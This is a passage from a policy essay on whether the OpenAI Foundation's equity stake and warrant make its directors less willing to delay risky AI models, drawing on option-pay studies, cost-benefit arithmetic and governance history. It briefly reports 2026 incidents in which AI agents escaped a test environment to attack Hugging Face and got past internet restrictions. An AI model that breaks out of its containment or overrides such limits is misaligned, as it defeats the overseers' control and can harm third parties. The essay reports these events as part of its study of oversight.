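Many chief executives hold stock options, which work like warrants, and economists have studied for decades whether options make them reckless. Theory gives no clear answer. Convexity makes volatility attractive, but options also tie more of an executive's wealth to the share price, so a risk-averse executive may run the company more cautiously. In *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, Shue and Townsend (2017) follow the economist Stephen Ross in calling this second force the magnification effect.

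Comparing companies that grant many options with those that grant few can't show whether options increase risk-taking, because boards may grant more options when they already want more risk. Shue and Townsend avoided this problem by using the timing of grants at large US companies from 1992 to 2010. Some companies fix the dollar value of a chief executive's yearly grant for about two years and then raise it, so grants jump on a schedule. Others fix the number of options, so the value of each grant rises when the company's industry has a good year on the stock market.

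Both methods gave similar results. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. For a company with a volatility of 40%, that means a rise to between 41.1% and 41.7%. Most of the increase came from borrowing, which makes shares swing more because lenders have to be paid first. The effect on investment was modest and generally not statistically significant, though there were some signs of a stronger effect in financial and high-tech companies.

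Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock options and managerial incentives for risk taking*, studied a 2005 change in US accounting rules, FAS 123R, that raised the reported cost of options without changing the incentives they give managers. Companies cut back on options, but the study found no clear link between options and risk-taking.

Shue and Townsend object that the rule change reached all companies at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Many companies also replaced the options with shares that executives received only if they hit a performance target, which pay off much like options. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* addressed the first problem by studying oil and gas producers, which can hedge against price swings. After the rule change, producers that had paid their chief executives in options hedged far more than similar producers that had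 not, or that had already adopted the new accounting voluntarily. On balance, this evidence suggests that option pay does increase risk-taking, though probably modestly.

This result may not carry over to the Foundation. The executives in these studies owned their options, while the Foundation's directors can't keep any of what the warrant pays. That makes a gamble less attractive to them, but it also removes a reason for caution, because their own savings aren't at stake. The contracts also differ. Almost all the options that Shue and Townsend studied had a strike price equal to the share price when they were granted, so an ordinary good year made them valuable.

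The directors also work under rules that executives don't face. The mission-only clause covers the Foundation's interests as a stockholder, and OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires directors on both boards to take yearly training on their duty to the mission.

Those rules cover safety, but the clearest effect in the executive studies was on debt. If the warrant changes the Foundation's behavior in a similar way, the most likely result is more tolerance for financial risk. OpenAI already carries a lot of financial risk. Rolfes puts its commitments to buy computing power and other infrastructure at about $1.2 trillion, and expects the computing bill for 2028 alone to exceed that year's revenue. A board can approve such commitments as ordinary business decisions, but they could still affect safety later, because a company with large bills finds it harder to hold back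 a product.

### The earlier claim on extreme success

The Foundation had a financial interest in extreme success long before it had a warrant. When OpenAI (2019) created its for-profit arm, it capped what investors and employees could earn and gave everything above the caps to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees.

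The caps varied between investors. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects public statements about the cap, notes that OpenAI negotiated each later cap separately and that in 2021 Altman described the multiple as "single digits now". It also cites reports, which OpenAI had not confirmed, that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine once estimated the caps at a total of about $272 billion, which Mowshowitz thinks was too low. If that total grew by 20% a year, faster than the 16.6% a year that the warrant requires of the share price, it would reach $4.2 trillion after 15 years.

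This table compares the two arrangements in 2040. It crudely treats the company's value as the total profit available to share out, and it leaves out the roughly 2% of ordinary equity that the nonprofit reportedly held before.

| Company's value in 2040 | Old claim, caps fixed at $272 billion | Old claim, caps grown to $4.2 trillion | 26% stake plus a warrant over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0.7 trillion | 0 | $0.26 trillion |
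| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $5.8 trillion | $3.1 trillion |

If the caps were fixed, the nonprofit gave up most of its potential wealth. If they were rising, it is better off now unless the company becomes worth more than about $5.8 trillion. Mowshowitz assumes something close to fixed caps and puts the loss at more than $250 billion. Experts disagreed just as widely before the deal. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that when the whole company was worth $157 billion, they could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

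Altman defended dropping the caps by arguing that many companies would build artificial general intelligence, so no single one was likely to earn the profits OpenAI had once imagined. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* replied that investors reportedly wanted the caps gone, though caps nobody expects to reach shouldn't bother them. This seems right, and it suggests that investors saw some real chance of hitting the caps.

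The old claim was a more extreme incentive than the warrant. Above the caps, the nonprofit would have received every extra dollar, compared with 26 cents today plus whatever the warrant adds. Below the caps, it had only its small equity stake, so it would have received little from a moderately successful OpenAI. Although its money depended almost entirely on a spectacular result, its board was willing to put the company at risk by firing Altman in 2023.

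OpenAI's 2019 rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake, and barred those directors from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But the nonprofit's own claim on profits above the caps did not disqualify anyone from voting, because the rules covered only directors' personal stakes.

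## Is lost charitable money a good reason to refuse a safety delay?

A director who wants to avoid a costly safety delay can give an unselfish reason. The Foundation gives its money away, so when its shares lose value, the people who lose are those its grants would have helped. The argument has four steps:

1. The Foundation turns the value of its OpenAI shares into charitable work.
2. A safety delay lowers the value of those shares.
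3. A delay therefore costs lives, or whatever other good the lost grants would have done.
4. The Foundation should accept a delay only if it does at least as much good as it costs.

This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. It allows safety delays but assigns them a cost, which is lower than one might expect.

### Who makes the argument

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have argued in full that lost charitable money is a good reason to refuse a safety delay. Its leaders have stated only the first step, that the nonprofit's stake in the company helps it pursue its mission. OpenAI (2025) told the California Attorney General in a May letter that a large shareholding would give the nonprofit resources for programs "consistent with the Nonprofit's mission". That September, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, wrote that the nonprofit would control the company and "share directly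 in its success". When the recapitalization closed, Taylor added that OpenAI would advance its mission "through both the business and the Foundation". If grants advance the mission, then losing them sets it back, but Taylor did not apply this to safety delays.

Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", as quoted in a September review of OpenAI's promises to the two states (Not For Private Gain, 2026). A director who sees the Foundation mainly as a grantmaker will tend to see a delay as lost grants. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so his remark may be weaker evidence of that view than it seems.

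### The price of six weeks in lives

On the earlier estimate, a six-week delay that OpenAI never makes up would cost the Foundation about $3.5 billion of a $200 billion stake. GiveWell is a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Its *Our Top Charities* estimates that the money GiveWell directed to its four top charities in 2022–2024 saved a life for every $3,500 to $5,500, depending on the charity. At $5,000 a life, $3.5 billion would save 700,000 people, more than malaria kills in a year.

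Suppose the delay reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people. If *r* is the reduction, the delay breaks even when

*r* × 8.3 billion = $3.5 billion ÷ $5,000

which gives an *r* of 0.0084%, or about one in 12,000.

An owner who cared only about money would want a reduction about 200 times larger, roughly 1.8 percentage points. So a director who takes the charitable argument seriously should be far more willing to delay than an ordinary shareholder, because anyone who counts the lives that grants would save also has to count the lives that a catastrophe would end.

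The next table varies the inputs one at a time.

| Assumption | Lives the lost grants would have saved | Cut needed in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion lost, $5,000 a life | 700,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| A life costs $3,500 | 1 million | 1 in 8,300 |
| A life costs $50,000 | 70,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| The stake is worth $300 billion | 1.1 million | 1 in 7,900 |
| A rival also takes 5% of OpenAI's value for good | 2.7 million | 1 in 3,100 |
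| $5 billion of sales arrive late, then OpenAI catches up | 4,400 | 1 in 1.9 million |

A six-week delay can more easily lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 12,000 if the total risk is large. Jones (2025) writes in an economics working paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, that many experts think the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large as the roughly 0.3% mortality risk of the Covid-19 pandemic. If the total is 0.3%, the delay has to remove about a 36th of it. Six weeks is an 87th of a decade, so the delay would have to reduce the risk by more than twice as much as its length alone suggests. If the total is 3%, removing a 360th is enough. Somebody with a low estimate of the danger could therefore accept the arithmetic and still reasonably refuse some delays.

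All of this counts only people alive today. Including future generations would make extinction much worse and the required reduction in risk much smaller. But Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes even when future generations are left out.

### Smaller catastrophes and useless delays

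The charitable argument is much stronger when the feared accident is smaller. If saving a life costs $5,000, the Foundation's whole $200 billion stake could in theory save 40 million people. By this accounting, an accident that bankrupts OpenAI but kills fewer than 40 million people does most of its damage by destroying the endowment.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Cut needed if OpenAI's shares keep their value | Cut needed if the shares become worthless |
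|---|---|---|
| 8.3 billion | 0.008 percentage points | 0.008 percentage points |
| 100 million | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 million | 7 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 70 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | no cut is large enough | 1.7 |

If a model might help someone carry out an attack that kills a million people but would not affect OpenAI's share price, a director using these numbers would refuse a six-week delay costing the Foundation $3.5 billion unless it made the attack at least 70 percentage points less likely. Most people would find that alarming, but the result assumes that OpenAI never makes up the lost six weeks. If it catches up and the Foundation loses only $22 million, the required reduction falls to 0.44 percentage points.

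A delay that reduces no risk fails the test at any price. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of when AI developers should slow down, shows what makes a pause useful. Let *m* be the share of the remaining danger that a month of safety research removes, *A* the future danger that this knowledge protects against, and *w* the monthly danger from systems that already exist. For a short pause, the risk avoided per month is

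*mA* − *w*

If researchers learn nothing, *m* is zero, and the pause only prolongs exposure to the existing danger. Suppose, for illustration, that the future danger is 2%, research removes 5% of it a month, and existing systems add 0.02% a month. A six-week pause then cuts the total danger by about 0.11 percentage points, 13 times the reduction needed in the extinction case. If existing systems posed no danger, research would need to remove only 0.3% of the future danger each month to break even.

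The value of a delay therefore depends on how OpenAI uses it. Six weeks could easily be worth $3.5 billion in lost grants if the company uses them for testing and repairs, but probably not if it is waiting for a committee meeting.

### Would the money save lives at $5,000 each?

The $5,000 figure makes the argument look stronger than it is. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), $303 million, or 71% of the funds it directed in 2025, went to programs outside its top charities. That leaves about $124 million for the top charities, and $3.5 billion is 28 times as much. Even if the Foundation spread the money over many years, it would run out of opportunities to save a life for $5,000 long before it had spent the full amount.

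The benefits of the Foundation's grants are also hard to predict, because they fund programs such as medical research rather than mainly buying mosquito nets. An Alzheimer's project could do enormous good if it produces a successful treatment, but very little if it fails. The Foundation doesn't appear to have published an estimate of what its grants achieve per dollar.

Some of the Foundation's grants may also replace money that the company would have spent anyway. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay for their partnerships from company funds. If OpenAI would otherwise have done the same, the Foundation's grant saved the company money and did little additional good.

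The argument is most persuasive for AI resilience grants, because they are meant to reduce the same dangers as a delay. If $3.5 billion of research would improve safety more than a six-week delay, a board that cared only about safety should prefer the money. But by June the Foundation had assigned only a small fraction of that sum to this work, and it can increase the amount without a higher share price. There is also a conflict of interest. Not For Private Gain warns that OpenAI might be biased against funding research that could reveal risks in its own models, since the findings could cost it money.

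Governments value a life at far more than $5,000. Jones notes that US policymakers use a figure of around $10 million, which makes avoiding a one-in-12,000 risk of death worth about $830 to each American. Across 340 million people, that comes to roughly $280 billion, 20 times the $14 billion that the delay would cost all of OpenAI's shareholders together. But the $10 million reflects what Americans will pay to reduce their own risk, while the $5,000 is what it costs to save a life in a poor country. A charity choosing between ways of saving lives should use the $5,000 figure, even though it makes delays look more expensive.

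### The money is a long way from being used

If the foundation gave away $1 billion a year, a $200 billion endowment would last 200 years without any growth. Losing $3.5 billion would eliminate the last three and a half years of grants, in the 2220s.

The loss would matter sooner if the Foundation gave more. At a 4% payout, $3.5 billion would fund $140 million of grants a year, enough to save 28,000 people by GiveWell's estimates of the cost of saving a life. But a charity can have a good reason to wait, because it can make larger grants later if its shares keep rising in value.

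Still, a board that refused a delay in order to save 700,000 lives would have to explain why it wasn't already saving them. It could give away an extra $3.5 billion this year, bringing its giving to 2.25% of the endowment, without releasing any model early. US law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year. *$1 billion is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that a 5% payout would have exceeded $7 billion a year even when the stake was worth about $150 billion. Hard-to-sell shares and too few staff do make it harder to give faster, but they also limit how soon a higher share price could save anyone. Not For Private Gain finds the slow pace especially surprising because Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of the year.

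### Other owners and rival companies

Three-quarters of the money at stake in a delay belongs to other shareholders. If OpenAI released a dangerous model to protect the Foundation's $3.5 billion, the other owners would keep about $10.5 billion, while the public would bear most of the risk. That would be an unfair way to raise money for charity, though the unfairness doesn't change how many people the Foundation's share could help.

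Some of the value OpenAI lost through a delay would also move elsewhere. If customers switch to a competitor, its owners get richer, and some of them give to charity too. Charities as a whole would then lose less than the Foundation does.

Competition also weakens the case for delay. If half of the apparent reduction in risk disappears because a rival releases an equally dangerous model, the delay must appear to cut risk by one in 6,000, instead of one in 12,000, to be worthwhile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how long AI developers can sustain a pause, assumes that a follower starts six months behind and needs about a year to catch a leader that has stopped. A six-week delay is well within that year, but the year is an assumption, and OpenAI may not have a six-month lead.

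### Delaying the benefits of AI

A delay may cost fewer lives through lost grants than through later medical cures. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that AI far more capable than humans could cure most diseases and reverse aging, and that about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. Over six weeks that is 7.1 million deaths, ten times the 700,000 lives in the grants calculation. If a six-week delay at OpenAI pushed the cures back by six weeks, the cut in extinction risk needed to justify it would rise to about one in 1,100.

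Bostrom's simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People today have about 40 years left on average. With the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or whenever *x* is below about 97%. This looks like an argument for extreme haste, but the alternative in this model is never. When Bostrom lets developers wait while safety research reduces the danger, waiting often becomes worthwhile, usually for less than ten years. For many settings the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A safety committee that holds back a finished model for six weeks is doing something close to that.

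The calculation in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only people alive now, and he does not present it as a complete moral view. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic expected people to quote it as a general case for speed even though it assumes away nearly all the practical problems.

The 7.1 million figure applies to OpenAI only if a delay at one company would hold up medical progress worldwide. If rivals would reach the same cures on schedule, the delay would do patients almost no harm, but those rivals may also create the same dangers. A director who discounts the safety benefit of a delay because rivals would carry on must also discount the lost cures for the same reason.

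### Can gifts make up for harm?

The arithmetic counts a death caused by a released model and a death because a grant never arrived as equal losses. Many moral views reject this. A factory owner who skips a safety inspection can't excuse the resulting deaths by donating the savings to a hospital, even if the donation saves more people than the factory kills, because the victims' right not to be endangered is stronger than any claim the patients had on the owner's profits.

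Someone who judges actions only by their results would reply that the patients' deaths matter just as much, and that every useful technology imposes some risk on people who never agreed to it. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands zero risk, but it is a weaker defense of accepting extra risk for the sake of money, because people usually justify a risky technology by the good that the technology itself does. For example, people accept that ambulances sometimes hit pedestrians because ambulances save patients, not because of any donations the ambulance company makes.

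On this view, the committee should weigh the benefits of AI when it considers a delay, but give little or no weight to the Foundation's grants. OpenAI's charter may make a similar distinction.

### What the mission-only clause covers

Delaware law normally requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance its purpose against the interests of stockholders and of anyone else the company materially affects, according to the statute quoted in Lawfare. OpenAI's charter replaces that balance on safety and security issues. Under paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company's board must "consider only the Mission" on these issues and may not weigh "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists nearly the same commitment.

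The Foundation is a stockholder, so on a strict reading the value of its shares is a pecuniary interest that directors must ignore. That interest is still financial even if the Foundation plans to give the money away. If it weren't, the phrase "or any other interest" would still seem to cover it.

A director could answer that lost grants matter to the mission. The clause requires directors to consider the whole mission of benefiting humanity, not safety alone. 凤凰网 reported a Foundation spokesperson as saying that the shares will support that mission. Even Not For Private Gain, a persistent critic, considers the Foundation's grant areas consistent with the mission. On this broad reading, a director who considers Alzheimer's grants during a safety decision is doing what the clause requires.

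The strict reading is more convincing because the broad one would leave the clause with little effect. The Foundation holds the same stock as other investors, so if directors may count its losses, they have a reason to protect the share price in every safety decision. The ban on considering stockholders' interests was meant to prevent this. The strict reading still lets directors consider the medical and other benefits of the AI itself, because those serve the mission without depending on the value of anyone's shares.

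A director who reads the mission broadly enough to include the grants must also count the people a catastrophe would kill, and so again has to weigh 700,000 lives against a one-in-12,000 chance of losing 8.3 billion.

Not For Private Gain, whose members include several lawyers, calls the clause a critical foundational requirement but does not appear to address whether grants count. It mainly objects that the clause does not explicitly cover other decisions in which money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security".

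Another gap in the wording is that it covers the company's board and the members of the Safety and Security Committee, but not the Foundation's full board. The Foundation's directors owe duties to the mission and its public beneficiaries, and also to the Foundation itself. They may have more freedom to consider the endowment when they decide who sits on the committee or whether to remove a company director.

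### Who could enforce it

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the clearest power to act. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She has said her staff are "not shy to go into the courtroom". Members of the public can't enforce the memorandum because its terms apply only to the Foundation and the California Attorney General.

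Delaware law also lets stockholders sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its public purpose against other interests, if they hold at least 2% of its shares. At OpenAI's November valuation, 2% is worth $25 billion. If OpenAI went public, $2 million of shares would be enough, so many more people could sue. It is unclear whether the same threshold applies to a suit over the mission-only clause, which replaces the usual balancing. Either way, few investors would want to sue for a delay that lowers the value of their own shares.

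Proving a violation of the clause would be hard. A committee that approved a release because it feared losing grants could say it found the model safe enough, and an outsider couldn't tell the difference. Not For Private Gain has asked the attorneys general to require records, written at the time, showing that the committee considered only the mission. In its September 2026 review, the group rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause, but it inferred this from safety incidents at the company, not from evidence of what the directors had considered.

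## Has money shaped the nonprofit's decisions at OpenAI so far?

If the Foundation's wealth makes its directors lenient, the effect should appear in decisions where money and the mission conflicted. OpenAI's history includes several possible examples, but the nonprofit made only some of those decisions, and outsiders rarely know its reasons. The nonprofit's reported equity was only about 2% before October 2025, so its earlier decisions offer a rough comparison with its later ones.

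### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, while employees were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors. The timing was especially bad for the share price, which suggests the board was not trying to protect it.

The board's main complaint was about Altman's honesty, not a particular model. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, former directors testified that Altman had not been truthful with them. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist who helped remove him, called the attempt a "Hail Mary" that followed about a year of concern, according to Wang (2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The episode suggests that the old board would risk the company over a loss of trust. It doesn't show how that board would have handled a request to hold back a profitable model for six weeks.

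Sutskever is also an exception among the directors, who generally had little or no equity. In May 2026 he estimated his stake at about $7 billion. It was presumably worth much less in 2023, but it gave him a personal reason to avoid a crisis. He voted to remove Altman anyway, though he changed sides within days.

Money probably helped to reverse Altman's dismissal, through the financial interests of employees and Microsoft rather than those of the nonprofit. Employees who expected to sell shares had a reason to want the company back to normal, and many were also loyal to Altman. Microsoft had an investment to protect. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding Altman's return. He testified that Microsoft was trying to stabilize OpenAI, while also preparing to hire Altman and his staff if necessary. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the nonprofit's safeguards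 seemed to have been "ripped out or lost its teeth". Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children, so she was not a neutral witness.

The nonprofit has had no comparable public fight with the company since the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. This is what we would expect if money shaped its decisions, because the nonprofit now has far more equity to lose. But most of the 2023 directors left soon after the dismissal, and their successors had just watched nearly the whole staff threaten to quit, so they might have been just as cautious if the nonprofit had held only a 2% stake.

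### Musk's offer and the exchange of claims

In February 2025 a group led by Musk's company xAI offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the board refused. Taylor testified that the offer surprised him because a takeover by for-profit investors "felt contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit" Musk had already filed (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*).

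The board's refusal of Musk's offer is weak evidence for any particular motive, because several motives favored refusing. The offer was near the top of the range of experts' estimates, made a few months earlier, of what the nonprofit was owed, which ran from $1 billion to $100 billion. But eight months after the refusal, the nonprofit had shares worth $130 billion, a warrant and voting control. The board could have refused purely for money, because it expected to do better, or purely for the mission, because it didn't want to hand control to a rival. Altman, who sat on the board, also had his own reasons not to sell to Musk.

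By refusing the offer, the board kept the nonprofit financially dependent on OpenAI. If the buyers had paid in cash, the nonprofit could have spent about $3.9 billion a year, at a 4% payout, whatever happened to OpenAI afterward.

The nonprofit's next big financial decision was to exchange its old claim on profits for the 26% stake and the warrant. Whether this was a good trade depends on whether the investors' caps were fixed or rising. Outsiders don't know which they were, so they can't tell from the exchange whether the board was trying to maximize the charity's wealth.

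The company had a strong interest in the exchange because investors wanted the caps removed. The directors may therefore have put OpenAI's ability to raise money ahead of the nonprofit's claim. If so, money influenced the nonprofit through the company's need for capital, not through a wish to protect the endowment.

The board also did not choose the terms freely. Delaware's attorney general opened a review in October 2024 in response to news that OpenAI planned to convert the nonprofit into a for-profit company, according to Delaware News (2025), the state's official news site. Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in the final agreements with Delaware and California. The nonprofit's continued control is therefore partly evidence of what the two states demanded.

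At the trial, OpenAI's side often pointed to the nonprofit's wealth. Altman said he did not believe he could have got "much more than $200billion into a non-profit" by any other route, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jury that the Foundation was probably the best-resourced nonprofit in the world. This is a natural defense against a charge of stealing a charity, so it is weak evidence of how the directors weigh money against safety. The verdict doesn't help answer that question either, because the jury found on May 18 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims on that basis.

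### The two delays the committee requested

Kolter gave the best direct evidence of the nonprofit using its power. He testified in May 2026 that the Safety and Security Committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models." On many other occasions, he said, it asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. He reported no pushback from the company.

These delays suggest that the Foundation sometimes slows the company down. They are weaker evidence about the influence of its stake, because Kolter's published testimony does not date the requests. He joined the board in August 2024, more than a year before the recapitalization, so one or both delays may have happened while the nonprofit still had its old claim on profits.

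The absence of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that managers saw little reason to fight delays that only postponed some sales and cost the company little money. Outsiders don't know how long the two delays lasted or which models they affected, so they can't tell whether the committee has ever asked for anything that would cost the company much more.

Kolter also testified that in his experience OpenAI had not "prioritized profit over safety". He was under oath and knows far more about the committee's work than its critics do. But he was a defense witness in a case about whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and he was describing the work of a committee he leads.

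### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's 2026 pauses in training were larger and more public. In July the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was also finding signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28.

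The second pause began after an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's November report *Managing frontier AI risk*.

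Management appears to have decided on both pauses. The August announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), uses "we" for the company throughout and never mentions the Foundation, its board or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI used "we" the same way in September, in a passage quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The committee may have asked for the pauses in private, and OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the Hugging Face attack. But there is no public evidence that the Foundation forced the company to pause.

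OpenAI has not given a dollar cost for either pause. It wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. In September it also abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that customers noticed little because ChatGPT and the company's service for developers kept working.

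By the earlier model's rough estimate, a $300 billion stake growing at 16.6% a year would lose about $1.8 billion if a two-week pause left the whole company permanently two weeks behind. On the same assumption, the 11 days in September would cost another $1.4 billion. The real losses were probably much smaller, because most of the business kept running and OpenAI may have made up some of the time.

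Investors did not clearly penalize OpenAI, which they valued more highly in November than in March. The November valuation was still lower than the company had sought in September. The pauses may have contributed to the gap, as may the incidents themselves or doubts about OpenAI's spending. OpenAI announced the second pause while it was trying to raise money.

This looks like good news for anyone worried that money always wins. But the pauses had several other possible causes:

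- OpenAI's own safety policy already called for one. According to Fortune (2026), the policy required the company to "halt further development" of a model at the critical risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards.
- Politicians were paying attention. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). OpenAI announced the September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, as described by Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.
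- Other companies were also calling for restraint. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the leading AI developers had signed a joint letter on "pacing". Anthropic, which has a different ownership structure, suspended some of its own nonessential training after similar incidents.

An ordinary shareholder might have supported these pauses too, because AI agents that hack other companies invite lawsuits and regulation.

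The committee's handling of Astra may reveal more about the nonprofit than the pauses do. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model like Astra, according to a TechCrunch report republished by InternetUA. OpenAI released Astra in early September, days after restarting its largest training run. Not For Private Gain objects that the company had not yet updated its safety policy to specify the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI had listed several protections for Astra, including isolated testing and extra monitoring, but the group considers them improvised.

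A committee might have let the release go ahead because it was worried about the endowment, or because it had examined the protections and found them good enough. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by the time of the TechCrunch report, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his views.

### Staff, directors and the missing report

The Foundation's hiring gives some idea of its priorities. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and has recruited people to run its grant programs, including the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba for AI resilience. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it employs anyone to help oversee the company, although the committee's members all work part-time. On its front page in October, the Foundation said it was advancing its mission through "three initial priority programs", all areas of grantmaking. This fits Taylor's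 description of the nonprofit as a grantmaker.

An innocent explanation is that the Foundation needs grantmakers to give away the $25 billion it has promised, while the committee can draw on the company's own experts. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. But the committee then depends on information from the people it oversees, which would be a problem even if the Foundation owned no shares.

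Board appointments offer mixed evidence on whether money has shaped the nonprofit's decisions. In July, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their arrival with the planned stock market listing. Both banks are OpenAI customers.

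On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board. He sits only on the Foundation's board and its safety committee, and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He is the second of the Foundation's 11 directors who is not on the company's board, and his appointment met the requirement for two such directors about six weeks before the deadline.

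Christiano is an unlikely choice for a board that wants to avoid expensive delays. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and wrote that developers can slow down "as necessary". If losing control would kill everyone, a six-week delay would pass the earlier charitable test even if it removed only 1/480 of the one-year risk he estimated.

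*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, describes the appointment as closer to a public relations move, made during an uproar over safety. The agreement with California required OpenAI to appoint somebody, but not somebody with Christiano's views. He has only one vote on the Foundation's board, though, and his influence will depend on whether the committee follows his advice when a delay is costly.

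Directors' private business interests make this harder to interpret. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors in early September with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Such a director might favor fast growth because of the Foundation's shares, their own investments or a sincere belief that growth serves the mission.

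The company's first annual report on its mission could clear up some of these questions. The agreements with the two states require a public report at least once a year, so the first was due around late October 2026. None had appeared by early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since. The report might leave out financial conflicts, because the agreements require it to demonstrate progress toward the mission, and Ebrahim (2026) points out that the board of a public benefit corporation decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms.

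### Whose shares would the government get?

In July 2026 OpenAI reportedly proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. By early September it had not explained whether its own 5% would come from new shares or from existing holders, possibly including the Foundation.

At the November valuation, 5% of OpenAI is worth $62.5 billion. If the company issued new shares, it would dilute every owner equally, and the Foundation would lose about $14 billion to $16 billion. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, it would lose $62.5 billion, roughly a fifth of its holding, while the other shareholders would lose nothing. Not For Private Gain notes that this would also give OpenAI an advantage over competitors whose investors had to accept dilution.

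This choice would be an unusually good test of whose money matters to the directors, because the Foundation gains if the other shareholders pay, and vice versa. In a safety delay, both would lose. A board eager to protect the Foundation's endowment would insist on new shares, while a board that mainly served the company might let the Foundation pay. Letting the Foundation pay would suggest that its directors are too close to the company and that the size of the endowment isn't what drives them.

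### How much two delays can reveal

Even reliable information about a few decisions would leave a lot of doubt. Suppose a committee that ignores money formally delays 10% of the models it reviews, while one influenced by money delays 5%. If a committee reviews *n* models and delays each with probability *p*, the chance of exactly two delays is

[*n*(*n* − 1)/2] × *p*² × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 2)

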